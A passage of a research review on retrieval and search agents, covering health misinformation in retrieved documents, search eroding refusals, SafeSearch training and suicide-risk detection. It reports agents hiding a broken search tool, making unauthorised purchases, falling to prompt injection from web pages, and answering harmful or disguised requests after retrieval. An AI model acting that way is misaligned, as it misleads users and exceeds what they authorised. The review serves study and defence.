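The other experiments include some commercial models, but newer ones have since replaced them all. An and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted very differently to safe documents. Nawal and colleagues found that pages opposing the harmful behaviour raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 on the five-point scale, but raised those of two Gemini Flash models by 0.39 and 0.61.

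Pages that directly supply the requested material are a harder test. In their later study of languages, Nawal and colleagues offered such pages to four commercial models, which could decline to open them. In English, the models opened between 21% and 49% of the pages. After opening one, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a harmful answer in 21% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 44%, GPT-4.1 in 47% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 74%. These figures include requests for copyrighted text. The study had no condition without documents, so its results don't show how much the pages contributed to the harmful answers.

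## How language models use correct and incorrect health evidence

When a health question is innocent, the danger is that the retrieved documents disagree and the model repeats the wrong one.

### Two documents about coffee

For *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) collected 920 pairs of documents that give opposite answers to 81 health questions. For the question "Can coffee help you lose weight?", one document recommends green coffee as "useful for weight loss". In the other, the answer to whether coffee can magically make people lose weight is "Of Course Not!" Zhang and colleagues count yes as the correct answer because a pooled analysis of studies found that caffeine "might promote" loss of weight and body fat.

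For every pair, Zhang and colleagues gave models this question alone, with each document, and with both documents in each order, and required a yes or no answer. The table shows how often three of the models were right across the whole set.

| What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 77.5% | 80.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct document | 97.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
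| Incorrect document | 64.5% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 83.3% | 59.6% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 78.8% | 54.4% |

A model that always answered "no" would score nearly as well as the models in the first row, because "no" is the right answer in 73.5% of cases. The results in the third row partly reflect the instructions, which told the models to answer from the documents. When given both documents, in either order, GPT-4o scored higher than it did without documents. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with documents than without them, even when the documents were correct. The documents average 2,347 words, which may be too much for a small model to use well.

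The coffee pair also shows why the choice is hard. The correct document reads like a supplement advertisement, and the incorrect one reads like a warning against such advertisements.

### One good or bad page

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) uses 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments from the 2020 TREC health track and 27 about general health from the 2021 track. Each question comes with up to ten documents that the track labeled helpful and up to ten it labeled harmful.

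They also used misleading documents that a language model had written in six styles. The mildest documents reword an existing harmful page. Others reverse the facts in a helpful page or imitate examples of harmful pages. In the most extreme style, called "Liar", the model gets only the question and the wrong answer it has to defend.

Six models answered each question with no document and then with one document at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the stance of each answer, and its labels mostly matched those of a second judge model (kappas of 0.90 and 0.82). These are the shares of correct answers for the general health questions in their original wording.

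| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |

Every model's accuracy was above 90% when it was given one helpful page and below 50% when it was given one harmful page from the real web. High unaided accuracy gave little protection against harmful pages. GPT-4.1 answered 24 of the 27 questions correctly unaided, but was wrong most of the time when given a single harmful page.

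These figures allow a rough estimate of how good a retriever has to be before it is worth using. Suppose GPT-4.1 receives one page, which is helpful with probability p and otherwise harmful. It does as well as it would with no page when

p × 98.2% + (1 − p) × 37.7% = 88.9%

so p is about 0.85. Claude 3.5 Haiku knew fewer of the answers, and for it the break-even point is about 0.56. In the top ten of the plain keyword search from the 2021 health track, only about 53% of the pages that took a side were right. The estimate is crude, because Amirshahi and colleagues picked clearly helpful and clearly harmful pages and real systems retrieve several at once. Still, it suggests that a retriever good enough to help a weak model can make a strong one worse.

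### Questions that lean the wrong way

Users often include a belief in what they ask, so Amirshahi and colleagues wrote two more versions of each question. In the first, the user doubts a claim they have heard that the treatment works. The second begins "My doctor told me that" the treatment works, and asks for more information on how it works. The first version leans towards the right answer and the second towards the wrong one if the treatment doesn't work, and the reverse if it does.

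Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of general health questions correctly when the question favored the correct answer and 66.7% when it favored the wrong one. A helpful page raised these figures to 97.4% and 93.0%, nearly closing the gap. A harmful page lowered them to 50.9% and 32.6%, so accuracy was lowest when both the question and the page favored the wrong answer.

Amirshahi and colleagues report the same order for every model and both sets of questions, but their detailed results include exceptions. On COVID-19 questions without documents, GPT-4.1 scored 90.8% whichever way the question leaned. With helpful pages on general health, GPT-5 did slightly better on questions that leaned the wrong way.

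The templates also differ in more than direction. One cites a doctor and asks how the treatment works rather than whether it works, so a model that just answers the question will seem to agree. The audit of Google's AI Overviews on pregnancy and baby care found no such effect, possibly because its questions stated no belief and cited nobody.

### Mixtures

Real retrievers return a mixture of correct and incorrect evidence. Amirshahi and colleagues tested such mixtures only on GPT-4.1. For general health questions worded to favor the correct answer, the model was right 1.7% of the time when given only a Liar document. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when the helpful page came first and 45.0% when it came second, still far below the 92.5% the model achieved with no documents.

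The researchers concluded that document order made little difference. In the coffee experiment, GPT-4o did 13 points better when the correct document came first, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better when it came last, so an operator can't rely on document order to protect users.

The next test copied the laboratory study in which sixty students judged treatments after seeing eight correct results and two incorrect ones, or the reverse. GPT-4.1 received ten passages in the same proportions. When eight were helpful, it was right nearly every time, whatever the other two contained. When eight were Liar passages and the question was about general health, it was right 4.4% of the time if the question leaned toward the correct answer and never if it leaned toward the incorrect one. The model followed the majority more closely than the students, who were still right 23% of the time when most results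 were incorrect. But the model's misleading passages were written to deceive, unlike the students' incorrect results. The majority also always came first, so the test can't separate the effect of the number of passages from the effect of their order. The percentages are consistent with about 23 general questions and 16 on COVID-19, so a single question would change the score by four to six percentage points.

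In the last test, the mixture came from the rankings of monoT5, the relevance model that had made results in the health track both more helpful and more harmful. The artificial documents made up about 77% of the general health collection but 94% of the passages that monoT5 ranked in the top ten. Helpful pages made up 13% of the collection and 5% of those passages. GPT-4.1 then answered 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. Much of this result is due to the number of misleading documents the researchers had planted, and a real index would contain far fewer. But ranking by relevance still produced a worse mixture than random selection would have.

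### Why COVID-19 questions held up better

When given a harmful page, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 70.3% of neutral COVID-19 questions, compared with 37.7% of general ones. With Liar documents, its accuracy fell to 19.2% and 4.4%, respectively. All six models were more accurate on the COVID-19 questions.

Amirshahi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers trained their models hardest against pandemic misinformation because it received so much attention. The models may instead have learned more about COVID-19 than about the other topics. That seems true of Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both sets without documents. The harmful COVID-19 pages may also have been milder than the other harmful pages, since they were news articles and the others came from the general web. That can't explain the gap for Liar documents, which a model generated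 from scratch for both sets.

If training is the reason, the protection covers claims that have been in the news. But most web searches are probably closer to the general questions, such as whether toothpaste helps with pimples or duct tape with warts.

### Match and credibility

People judge a page partly by its references, its tone and who published it. Wan, Wallace and Klein tested whether the same features affect language models in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They collected web paragraphs on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave a model one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer agrees with it. For example, if a paragraph is paired with six opposing paragraphs, each in both orders, and the model's answer agrees with it in nine of the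 twelve trials, its win rate is 75%.

The researchers then edited the paragraphs and compared each edit with a control, which added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding a first line that said the text was about the question raised it substantially. Paragraphs with embeddings close to the question's also won more often in all but one of the five models, GPT-4.

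A close match to the question may therefore help a page twice, first when the retriever picks it and again when the generator chooses between pages. But Wan and colleagues had removed web addresses and dates, so the models usually couldn't identify a paragraph's publisher. Many of the questions also have no settled answer, so choosing the closer match was not always a mistake.

Newer models do respond to the publisher when it is shown. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. They generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. But when the same social media account's version appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's. Attributing a single copy of the text to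 two accounts had much less effect, so repeating the text mattered more than adding a source. A false health claim that many websites have copied would have the same advantage.

They also respond to signs of careful method, including false ones. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on a simulated work chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One of the three scenarios was about how common a disease is. They measured the influence of one source as

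influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (that source's figure − average of the others)

If the other sources average 82% and the lone source gives 49%, a model's estimate of 60% is 22 of the 33 percentage points towards the lone source, so that source's influence is 22/33, or 0.67.

A plausible description of the source's method greatly increased its influence. Adding valid statistics increased it further, and adding statistically impossible ones had about 74% as much effect. The models could often spot impossible statistics when they reviewed a claim alone. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the impossible public health statistic 96% of the time this way, but questioned it in its written reasoning only 1.7% of the time when combining all four sources. GPT-5.4 identified it only 20% of the time even when reviewing the claim alone.

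The 2024 finding that models largely ignore marks of credibility no longer holds in general. The concern behind it remains, because a bad source can also display those marks. Neither of the newer studies repeated the test of adding a first line about the question, so it is unclear how much a close match to the question still influences current models.

### When the evidence is true but doesn't help

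A model can also give a worse answer from documents that contain nothing false. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts traced where answers went wrong. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 patients' questions and 100 exam-style questions, with and without 16 passages from medical literature, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. For each question, the researchers listed the facts that an adequate answer needs. A passage on the right subject counted as relevant only if it supported at least one of those facts.

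| Stage | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Retrieved passages that were relevant | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Retrieval | Needed facts found in the passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Selection | Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Selection | Needed facts found in the cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Generation | Answers free of factual errors, without documents | 68.0% | 39.5% |
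| Generation | Answers free of factual errors, with documents | 62.0% | 38.5% |

The first failure was in retrieval. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

The second problem was the choice of passages to cite. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones and left many relevant ones uncited. For example, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

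When generating answers from retrieved passages, the models omitted information they would otherwise have included. For needed facts that were missing from the passages, Llama-3.1-8B's coverage fell from 46.7% without documents to 39.4% with them. Coverage rose from 51.9% to 57.1% for facts whose supporting passage the model found and cited. If retrieval misses a page, the model can therefore omit a warning it would have given without any documents.

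The experts agreed only moderately about what counted as a factual error, and GPT-4o's fall from 68% to 62% is a difference of 12 answers out of 200. The evidence that documents made the answers less accurate is therefore weaker than the evidence about retrieval and selection.

### Searching only trusted sources

Retrieval works best when the collection is reliable and contains the answer. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) restricted the search to 687 UK government documents on public health and tested 11 models on 7,929 multiple-choice questions. Retrieved documents raised accuracy substantially, and small open models with them matched or beat larger models without them. The best retriever combined keyword and embedding search and placed the right passage in its top ten results 99% of the time.

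This is close to a best case. A language model had written each question from one passage in the collection, so the collection always contained the answer. Official guidance is also less likely than the web to contradict itself. But such a collection covers only topics the government has written about. In the 2021 health track, restricting the search to credible pages made results safer but excluded many useful pages.

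Reranking by credibility keeps the larger collection. Vera, the health track system, removed more than three quarters of the incorrect documents from the top ten. GPT-4.1 was nearly always right when eight of its ten passages were helpful, so a change of that size could greatly affect the generated answer. But this reranking depends on having the correct answer, and a model that can already give that answer may not need the documents.

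### Better queries and a relevance filter

To address the failures they had found, Kim and colleagues searched with the model's draft answer instead of the user's question, and trained a filter on the experts' judgments to discard irrelevant passages. The table shows average accuracy on 2,374 medical exam questions.

| Model | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
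| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

All nine models tested did better with the improvements than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest still did best with no documents. On published clinical cases, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by five points, and the improvements recovered four of them. Strong models can probably answer most of the test questions without retrieval, so extra passages mainly add opportunities for error. Recent guidelines or a patient's own records might help even the strongest models, but the test questions rarely required either.

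Searching with a draft answer can also reinforce the draft's mistakes. In one child's case, the model first proposed the wrong infection, and the search then missed the evidence for the right one. The filter checks only whether a passage contains needed information, so it can let through a page that is relevant but false.

### Warnings and further training

Telling a model to be careful is the easiest remedy, but it works unevenly. Pradhan and Goley found that a general instruction to evaluate sources critically did almost nothing. An instruction to check whether the statistics were consistent lowered the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.24 and that of valid ones by 0.05. Their conclusion that no prompt made models properly selective seems slightly harsh given this result, but a checklist naming the exact flaws made Qwen 32B rely more on the impossible statistics.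 Schuster and colleagues found that a warning about repetition helped but usually didn't restore the models' original preference for official sources.

Further training worked better in the experiment. Gemma-3-4B was trained to give the same answer whether or not a text was repeated, and was also given a prompt about credibility. When a government source and an unnamed one disagreed, the combination cut the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 72.5% of the model's preference for the government source. The tests used short tables of invented facts, so the benefit for long health pages is unknown.

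Medical training gave mixed results in the study with the coffee question. When given only an incorrect document, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 60.8% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the original. A medical version of Qwen2.5-7B did worse than its original, with 41.5% compared with 54.7%.

### Showing the disagreement

Wan and colleagues suggest that a system could describe both sides of a dispute or ask the user for more detail. Models seldom do this unless asked. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models on conflicting facts with no named source, and added "Can't be answered" as an option. Eight of the models gave that option an average probability below 10%, although nothing in the text could settle the conflict.

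That test measures what the model chooses, not whether showing a disagreement helps the user. For the coffee question, an answer that mentioned both positions and the modest evidence for caffeine would be more accurate than a plain yes or no. But presenting both positions on a useless cancer treatment could make a settled question look open, especially if most retrieved pages recommend the treatment.

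## Search agents that choose their own queries

In most of the experiments so far, researchers either picked the documents themselves or searched with the user's own words. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes such a system as "pivoting as needed in reaction to information it encounters". The ranking function scores documents against the agent's query, which may leave out something the user said.

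### The message and the query

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, write the process as a loop. In round t, the model works from a context:

Cₜ = (instruction, x, earlier reasoning, earlier queries, earlier documents)

Here x is the user's message. The model produces either a final answer or a new query, qₜ. For each query, the retriever R returns documents, which join the context for the next round:

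Dₜ = R(qₜ)

The user's message appears in the first formula but not in the second, so the retriever works only from the query.

Suppose a parent writes, "My eight-month-old has been coughing for three nights. Does honey help?" The agent might search for "honey cough baby under one", which is a better query than "does honey help a cough" because it would probably bring up the warning about botulism. But the agent might also search for "honey cough evidence", find trials in older children, and follow up with "honey dose child cough bedtime". An assessor who saw only those two queries could give every result the top relevance score, because neither query mentions that the child is under one.

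More rounds of searching don't necessarily correct the omission. If each query had an independent one-in-five chance of leaving out the baby's age, three queries would all leave it out less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If the later queries build on the first, the chance stays at 20%. The agent can return to the parent's message, which remains in the context, but the message makes up a smaller share of that context as documents accumulate. Zhan and colleagues' agents could collect up to nine documents before answering.

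The main experiments on search agents measure a different kind of drift, from declining a harmful request to answering it. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to kidnap someone. An agent might search for recent kidnapping cases to explain the legal consequences, but end up summarising how the kidnappers did it.

### Five models with Wikipedia and the web

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini and four open models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters, each with and without search. One type of agent searched Wikipedia, and two others, built with the Agno and AutoGen software, searched the web through DuckDuckGo. The agents could decide whether to search.

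The harmful requests came from XSTest, a set of unsafe questions, and SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks such as spreading misinformation. A judge model scored the responses from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe). The table shows averages across the five models, calculated from the study's results.

| Measure | No search | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, XSTest | 97% | 80% | 78% | 83% |
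| Refusals, SafeArena | 84% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Safety score, XSTest | 4.91 | 4.53 | 4.58 | 4.61 |
| Safety score, SafeArena | 4.54 | 3.96 | 3.81 | 3.81 |

Yu and colleagues describe a decline in safety as access widens from none to Wikipedia to the web, but on these requests nearly all of the decline came with Wikipedia. Part of the drop may come from refusals that give no reasons, because the SafeArena scale gives a bare "I can't help with that" a 4 and only a refusal with reasons a 5.

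Their most striking claim is that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without search. Uncensored models are versions of the open models altered to stop them refusing. The claim holds mainly for the tests of social bias, which included questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. An agent that finds employment statistics may have a good reason to answer such a question. On the harmful requests, only Mistral's web agents scored below the uncensored version of the same model, and by less than 0.1 points.

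Giving models access to Wikipedia reduced refusals much less in larger models. In a separate test of Google's Gemma models, it lowered refusals on XSTest by 31 percentage points for the smallest model and by 6 points for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. On SafeArena, the drops were 58 and 21 points. But as Yu and colleagues stress, refusals fell at every size.

Yu and colleagues also tried telling the agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before writing a query and to check the answer afterwards. On SafeArena, this recovered about 40% of the refusals lost by the Agno web agents and 64% of those lost by the AutoGen ones. Such prompts therefore seem to be a partial remedy, although Yu and colleagues say that they "fail".

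### Does it matter what the agent reads?

Yu and colleagues also claim that the decline is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". If so, choosing better documents would do little to make agents safer.

The evidence comes from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, searching Wikipedia in three ways. The first version ran one search and read one document. The second ran up to four searches and read ten documents each time. The third did the same with better queries. On a separate set of factual claims, those queries raised the share of needed documents it found from 16.8% to 49.7%. Reading a single document caused most of the loss of safety. Reading more reduced safety only slightly further, and better queries, if anything, improved it slightly.

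This shows that the number of documents and the general quality of the search mattered little for this model. The content may still have mattered, because the researchers never varied the subject of the documents or how dangerous they were. If one document on the subject of a harmful request is enough to weaken a refusal, all three versions would do badly, as they did.

Another of the study's results fits the claim poorly. When the same model used an embedding retriever, it refused only 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 65% for the ordinary Wikipedia agent. The two agents ran on different software, so the retriever may not be the cause, but the way a model gets its documents seems to affect how often it refuses.

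Nawal and colleagues varied the subject of the pages their agents fetched. The agents gave more harmful responses after fetching relevant pages than with no page, but not after fetching irrelevant ones. In RAG-Safety-Bench, random documents made models safer. The claim that the content of retrieved text hardly matters is therefore probably wrong.

Fetching a page seems to have some effect of its own. Nawal and colleagues found that most of the rise in harm also occurred when they pasted the relevant page into the prompt, but about a fifth appeared only when the model fetched the page itself.

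To find out why, the researchers had models fetch the page in response to an innocent request and gave them the harmful request only afterwards. The average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 2.66 to 2.44, about the same as with a pasted page. Nawal and colleagues say a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has begun to act on it, which they call a commitment bias. The extra turn explains only part of the improvement, since adding an unrelated exchange before the request produced only about a third of it. Fetching the page before giving the model the request suits an assistant that opens a link the user has pasted, but it is harder for a search agent, which needs to know the request before it can write a query.

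These agents received a fixed web address and wrote no queries, so the experiment covers only what happens after a search. In a separate check that provided no address, 10 of 11 models chose to retrieve something for at least 5% of the harmful requests.

An agent's rewording could also hide a harmful request from a filter. When Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 both the request and the page, it blocked 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. The share of harmful pairs blocked fell to 35.0% when they replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages. A filter that is given the agent's bland query instead of the user's message might similarly lose much of its accuracy.

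### Training an agent to find answers

Developers often train search agents by rewarding correct answers. Zhan and colleagues tested how this affects safety, using agents that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with BM25. They trained two of the models on about 79,000 trivia questions, rewarding answers that exactly matched the key. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on harmful requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB) and StrongREJECT. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, judged the answers.

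| System | Harmful answers, RRB | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Correct on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| One search with the user's words | 44.3% | 51.0% | 48.8% |
| Search agent, untrained | 29.1% | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Search agent, trained for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 54.9% |

The untrained agent was safer than the system that always searched with the user's words, probably because it could choose not to search. Turning the larger Qwen-2.5-14B into an agent changed its rate of harmful answers little, from 10.5% to 11.8% on RRB and from 8.8% to 7.9% on StrongREJECT. But the rate for a Mistral model that had been the safest without search rose from 1.9% to 11.2% on StrongREJECT.

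Training for correct answers made the 7B agent more useful and less safe, and the effect on a 3B version was larger. But the outcome depended on the training method. The figures above are for PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. With GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, the trained 7B agent gave fewer harmful answers than the untrained one (23.0% on RRB and 20.0% on StrongREJECT) and did about as well on TriviaQA.

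On both sets of requests, harmful answers were most common when the agent had written an unsafe query and least common when it had not searched. Blocking unsafe queries reduced the trained agent's harmful answers on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents reduced them only to 35.2%. An unsafe query may therefore be largely a sign that the model is already going along with the request, rather than the cause of the harmful answer. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that capable retrievers can serve malicious queries as well as ordinary ones, so an unsafe query can still do damage.

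### A reward for safe queries

Zhan and colleagues' own method, SafeSearch, mixes the trivia questions with about 12,000 harmful requests. The reward for a properly formatted response to a harmful request is

reward = 0.5 × [F + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)]

F is the score for the final answer. It is −1.5 if the answer is unsafe and otherwise ranges from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful the answer is, so an answer that explains the law or suggests a safer alternative scores higher than a flat refusal. Each v is the score for one query. It is +1 if a judge model considers the query safe, −3.5 if it doesn't, and 0 if the agent doesn't make that search.

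The penalty for an unsafe query is 3.5 times the reward for a safe one. If p is the chance that the judge passes a query, the expected score is p − 3.5(1 − p), so the agent gains on average only when p is above about 78%.

The final answer still affects the reward far more than the query does. A safe answer with a helpfulness of 3 earns 1.505 after one safe query and 1.4825 after one unsafe query, while an unsafe answer after a safe query earns −0.745. But the query score applies at the end of the query, so it directly trains the agent's choice of query.

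| Training of the 7B agent | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Helpfulness of safe answers, RRB | Searched, RRB | Correct on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 2.55 | 72.8% | 54.9% |
| SafeSearch without the query reward | 8.9% | 5.8% | 2.42 | 41.9% | 54.7% |
| Full SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 2.69 | 21.8% | 54.9% |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the final answers, and the query reward removed most of the remaining harm. The agent lost no accuracy on TriviaQA and did slightly better on two harder sets of questions. It also searched much less on harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, the share of requests that led it to search fell from 68.6% to 4.9%, so much of its safety there came from not searching.

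The smaller 3B agent improved less, with harmful answers on StrongREJECT falling from 63.5% to 15.0%. On a set of requests disguised to get past safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 88.6% to 48.9%. The 7B agent's rate on the disguised requests fell from 87.3% to 1.9%, but its training requests came from the same source as those requests. Zhan and colleagues also seem to have used the same judge for training and testing, which could make the method look better than it is. Trivia questions rarely sound dangerous, so they can't be used to tell whether the agent has become too cautious about innocent questions on medicines or crime.

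The query reward would not help the parent of the coughing baby either. The query "honey cough evidence" is safely worded, so it would earn the full +1. To catch the missing age, the judge would have to compare the query with the parent's message and identify the age as important.

### Laboratories' tests of their own agents

The agents in these studies are small or old by current standards. For newer models, the companies' own tests are the main evidence.

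OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of how the model handles unsafe requests when it works as an agent. The tests check its actions as well as its final response. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the requests included help with fraud and with planning violent attacks. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at recognising possible harm and avoiding harmful actions.

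Other tests in the system card cover risks that come with browsing:

- **Planted instructions.** A web page can contain text meant to take control of an agent, known as a prompt injection. In an outside test that allowed 15 attempts per scenario, such attacks succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol.
- **Unwanted actions.** In deliberately difficult browser and office tasks, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, 3.0% of the time under the default rules on asking for confirmation. Sol did so 8.0% of the time.
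- **A broken search tool.** When a task needed search but the tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. An answer that hides the failure could leave a user thinking that it rests on current sources.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on malicious coding and computer-use tasks, influence campaigns and prompt injection. The model refused the malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did.

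These results suggest that newer agents are safer than older ones, but they don't isolate the effect of search, because none of the tests above compares the same model on the same requests with and without search.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent from the same family as the o3 model that can browse and carry out research in several steps. On unsafe requests about self-harm that included images, OpenAI rated 99.3% of the agent's responses as not unsafe, compared with 98.0% of o3's. The agent also did better in four of the other five categories, and slightly worse on attack planning (99.5% against 100%). Because the agent was trained separately, its better scores may reflect extra safety training and may be weak evidence of whether browsing itself makes a model more or less safe.

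## Questions whose wording does not show that the user is at risk

A search agent can leave a user's despair out of its query, just as it can leave out a baby's age. Suppose someone writes that their family would be better off without them, and a few messages later asks how to set household bills to pay automatically. Almost anyone else asking this would just want help with banking, but this person may be putting their affairs in order before a suicide attempt. Some other factual questions are riskier because the answer itself could help a person in crisis hurt themselves.

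### What the retriever receives

For the query "set up automatic bill payments", the best matches are banks' help pages, and an assessor would rightly grade them highly. The helpline boxes that search engines show for openly suicidal queries wouldn't appear, because they also depend on the query's wording.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT search typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, which it sends to other search providers. For business and education accounts, OpenAI sends these queries to Bing without account or device IDs. This protects users' privacy, but it also stops Bing from connecting the banking question with anything the same person asked earlier.

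The language model is better placed to notice the risk, because it can read the whole conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people ask a question and 100 of them are at risk of suicide. If half of those 100 mentioned despair earlier in the conversation, and so did one in a thousand of the others, then about 1 in 21 of the people who mentioned despair is at risk, compared with 1 in 10,000 of everyone who asked.

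| Group | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Those who mentioned despair earlier | 50 | about 1,000 | 4.8% |

A retriever that receives only the question can't tell these groups apart, but the model can. People who mentioned despair earlier are nearly 500 times more likely to be at risk. Even so, about 20 out of every 21 of them are not at risk, and half of all those at risk gave no sign.

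Other kinds of vulnerability can also be missing from a question's wording. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a judge model rated answers to health and money questions on a seven-point safety scale. It rated the answers 5 ("safe") without information about the user, but rated the same answers 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. When the researchers included as many as five facts about the user in the question, the new answers for highly vulnerable users scored almost 4, still about a point below the scores from a judge without the profile. The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the results suggest that giving a model the relevant facts does not ensure a safe answer.

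### Two prompts and five therapy bots

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested whether chatbots notice this kind of risk. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten prompts, two for each of five mental health symptoms. In one of the two prompts about suicide, the user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question about New York whose answer could help someone plan a suicide. In the other, the user says they want to hurt themselves, remarks on the weather, and then asks where to buy an ordinary product that can be dangerous. An answer to either prompt counted as appropriate only if it withheld the requested information.

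The team tested GPT-4o and four of Meta's Llama models, giving each a summary of good clinical practice and instructions to act as an expert therapist. In some runs, they placed the prompt after part of a real therapy transcript. They also gave the prompts to five commercial therapy bots and to 16 human therapists, each of whom saw half of the set.

| Who answered | Prompts | Appropriate answers |
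|---|---|---|
| Language models | The two about suicide | about 80% |
| Therapy bots | All ten | about 50% |
| Human therapists | All ten | 93% |

The bots' score also covers delusions and other symptoms, and each bot answered each prompt only once, so the score is weak evidence of how they respond to suicide risk. On the job-loss prompt, two of the five bots supplied the information. A third offered to look it up and asked whether the user was trying to stay occupied, which Moore and colleagues counted as appropriate because the bot had not yet given the information.

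In one reply, GPT-4o expressed sympathy, recommended a mental health professional or a support line, guessed that the user wanted a distraction, and then gave the information. This reply would have passed a test that checked only for a referral to help.

Moore and colleagues do not appear to have turned on retrieval. They describe no search tool or retrieved documents, and they sent the prompts straight to the models. But they could not control the software behind the commercial bots, so they cannot rule out that one of these bots used search.

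The 80% figure also depends on only two prompts. One mentions wanting to hurt oneself, which is a clear warning, but the other mentions a lost job, which is a weak one. If a model withheld the same facts from everyone who had lost a job, most of those people would be in no danger. The models would probably also do worse without the detailed instructions, which improved their answers considerably.

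### Indirect signs in newer tests

GPT-4o is now an old model, but in newer tests, models' recognition of distress also depends on how people express it. Rosebud's *CARE Pilot Study Methodology* reused the job-loss prompt in a test of 22 models and reports failures in all of them across its five scenarios. Rosebud makes a journaling app, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a case similar to the question about bills. A simulated user had set up automatic payments, written down passwords and put documents in a folder for a niece, and models praised this as "practical" and "responsible". Models did better when users named their symptoms, as in the scenarios about depression and anorexia.

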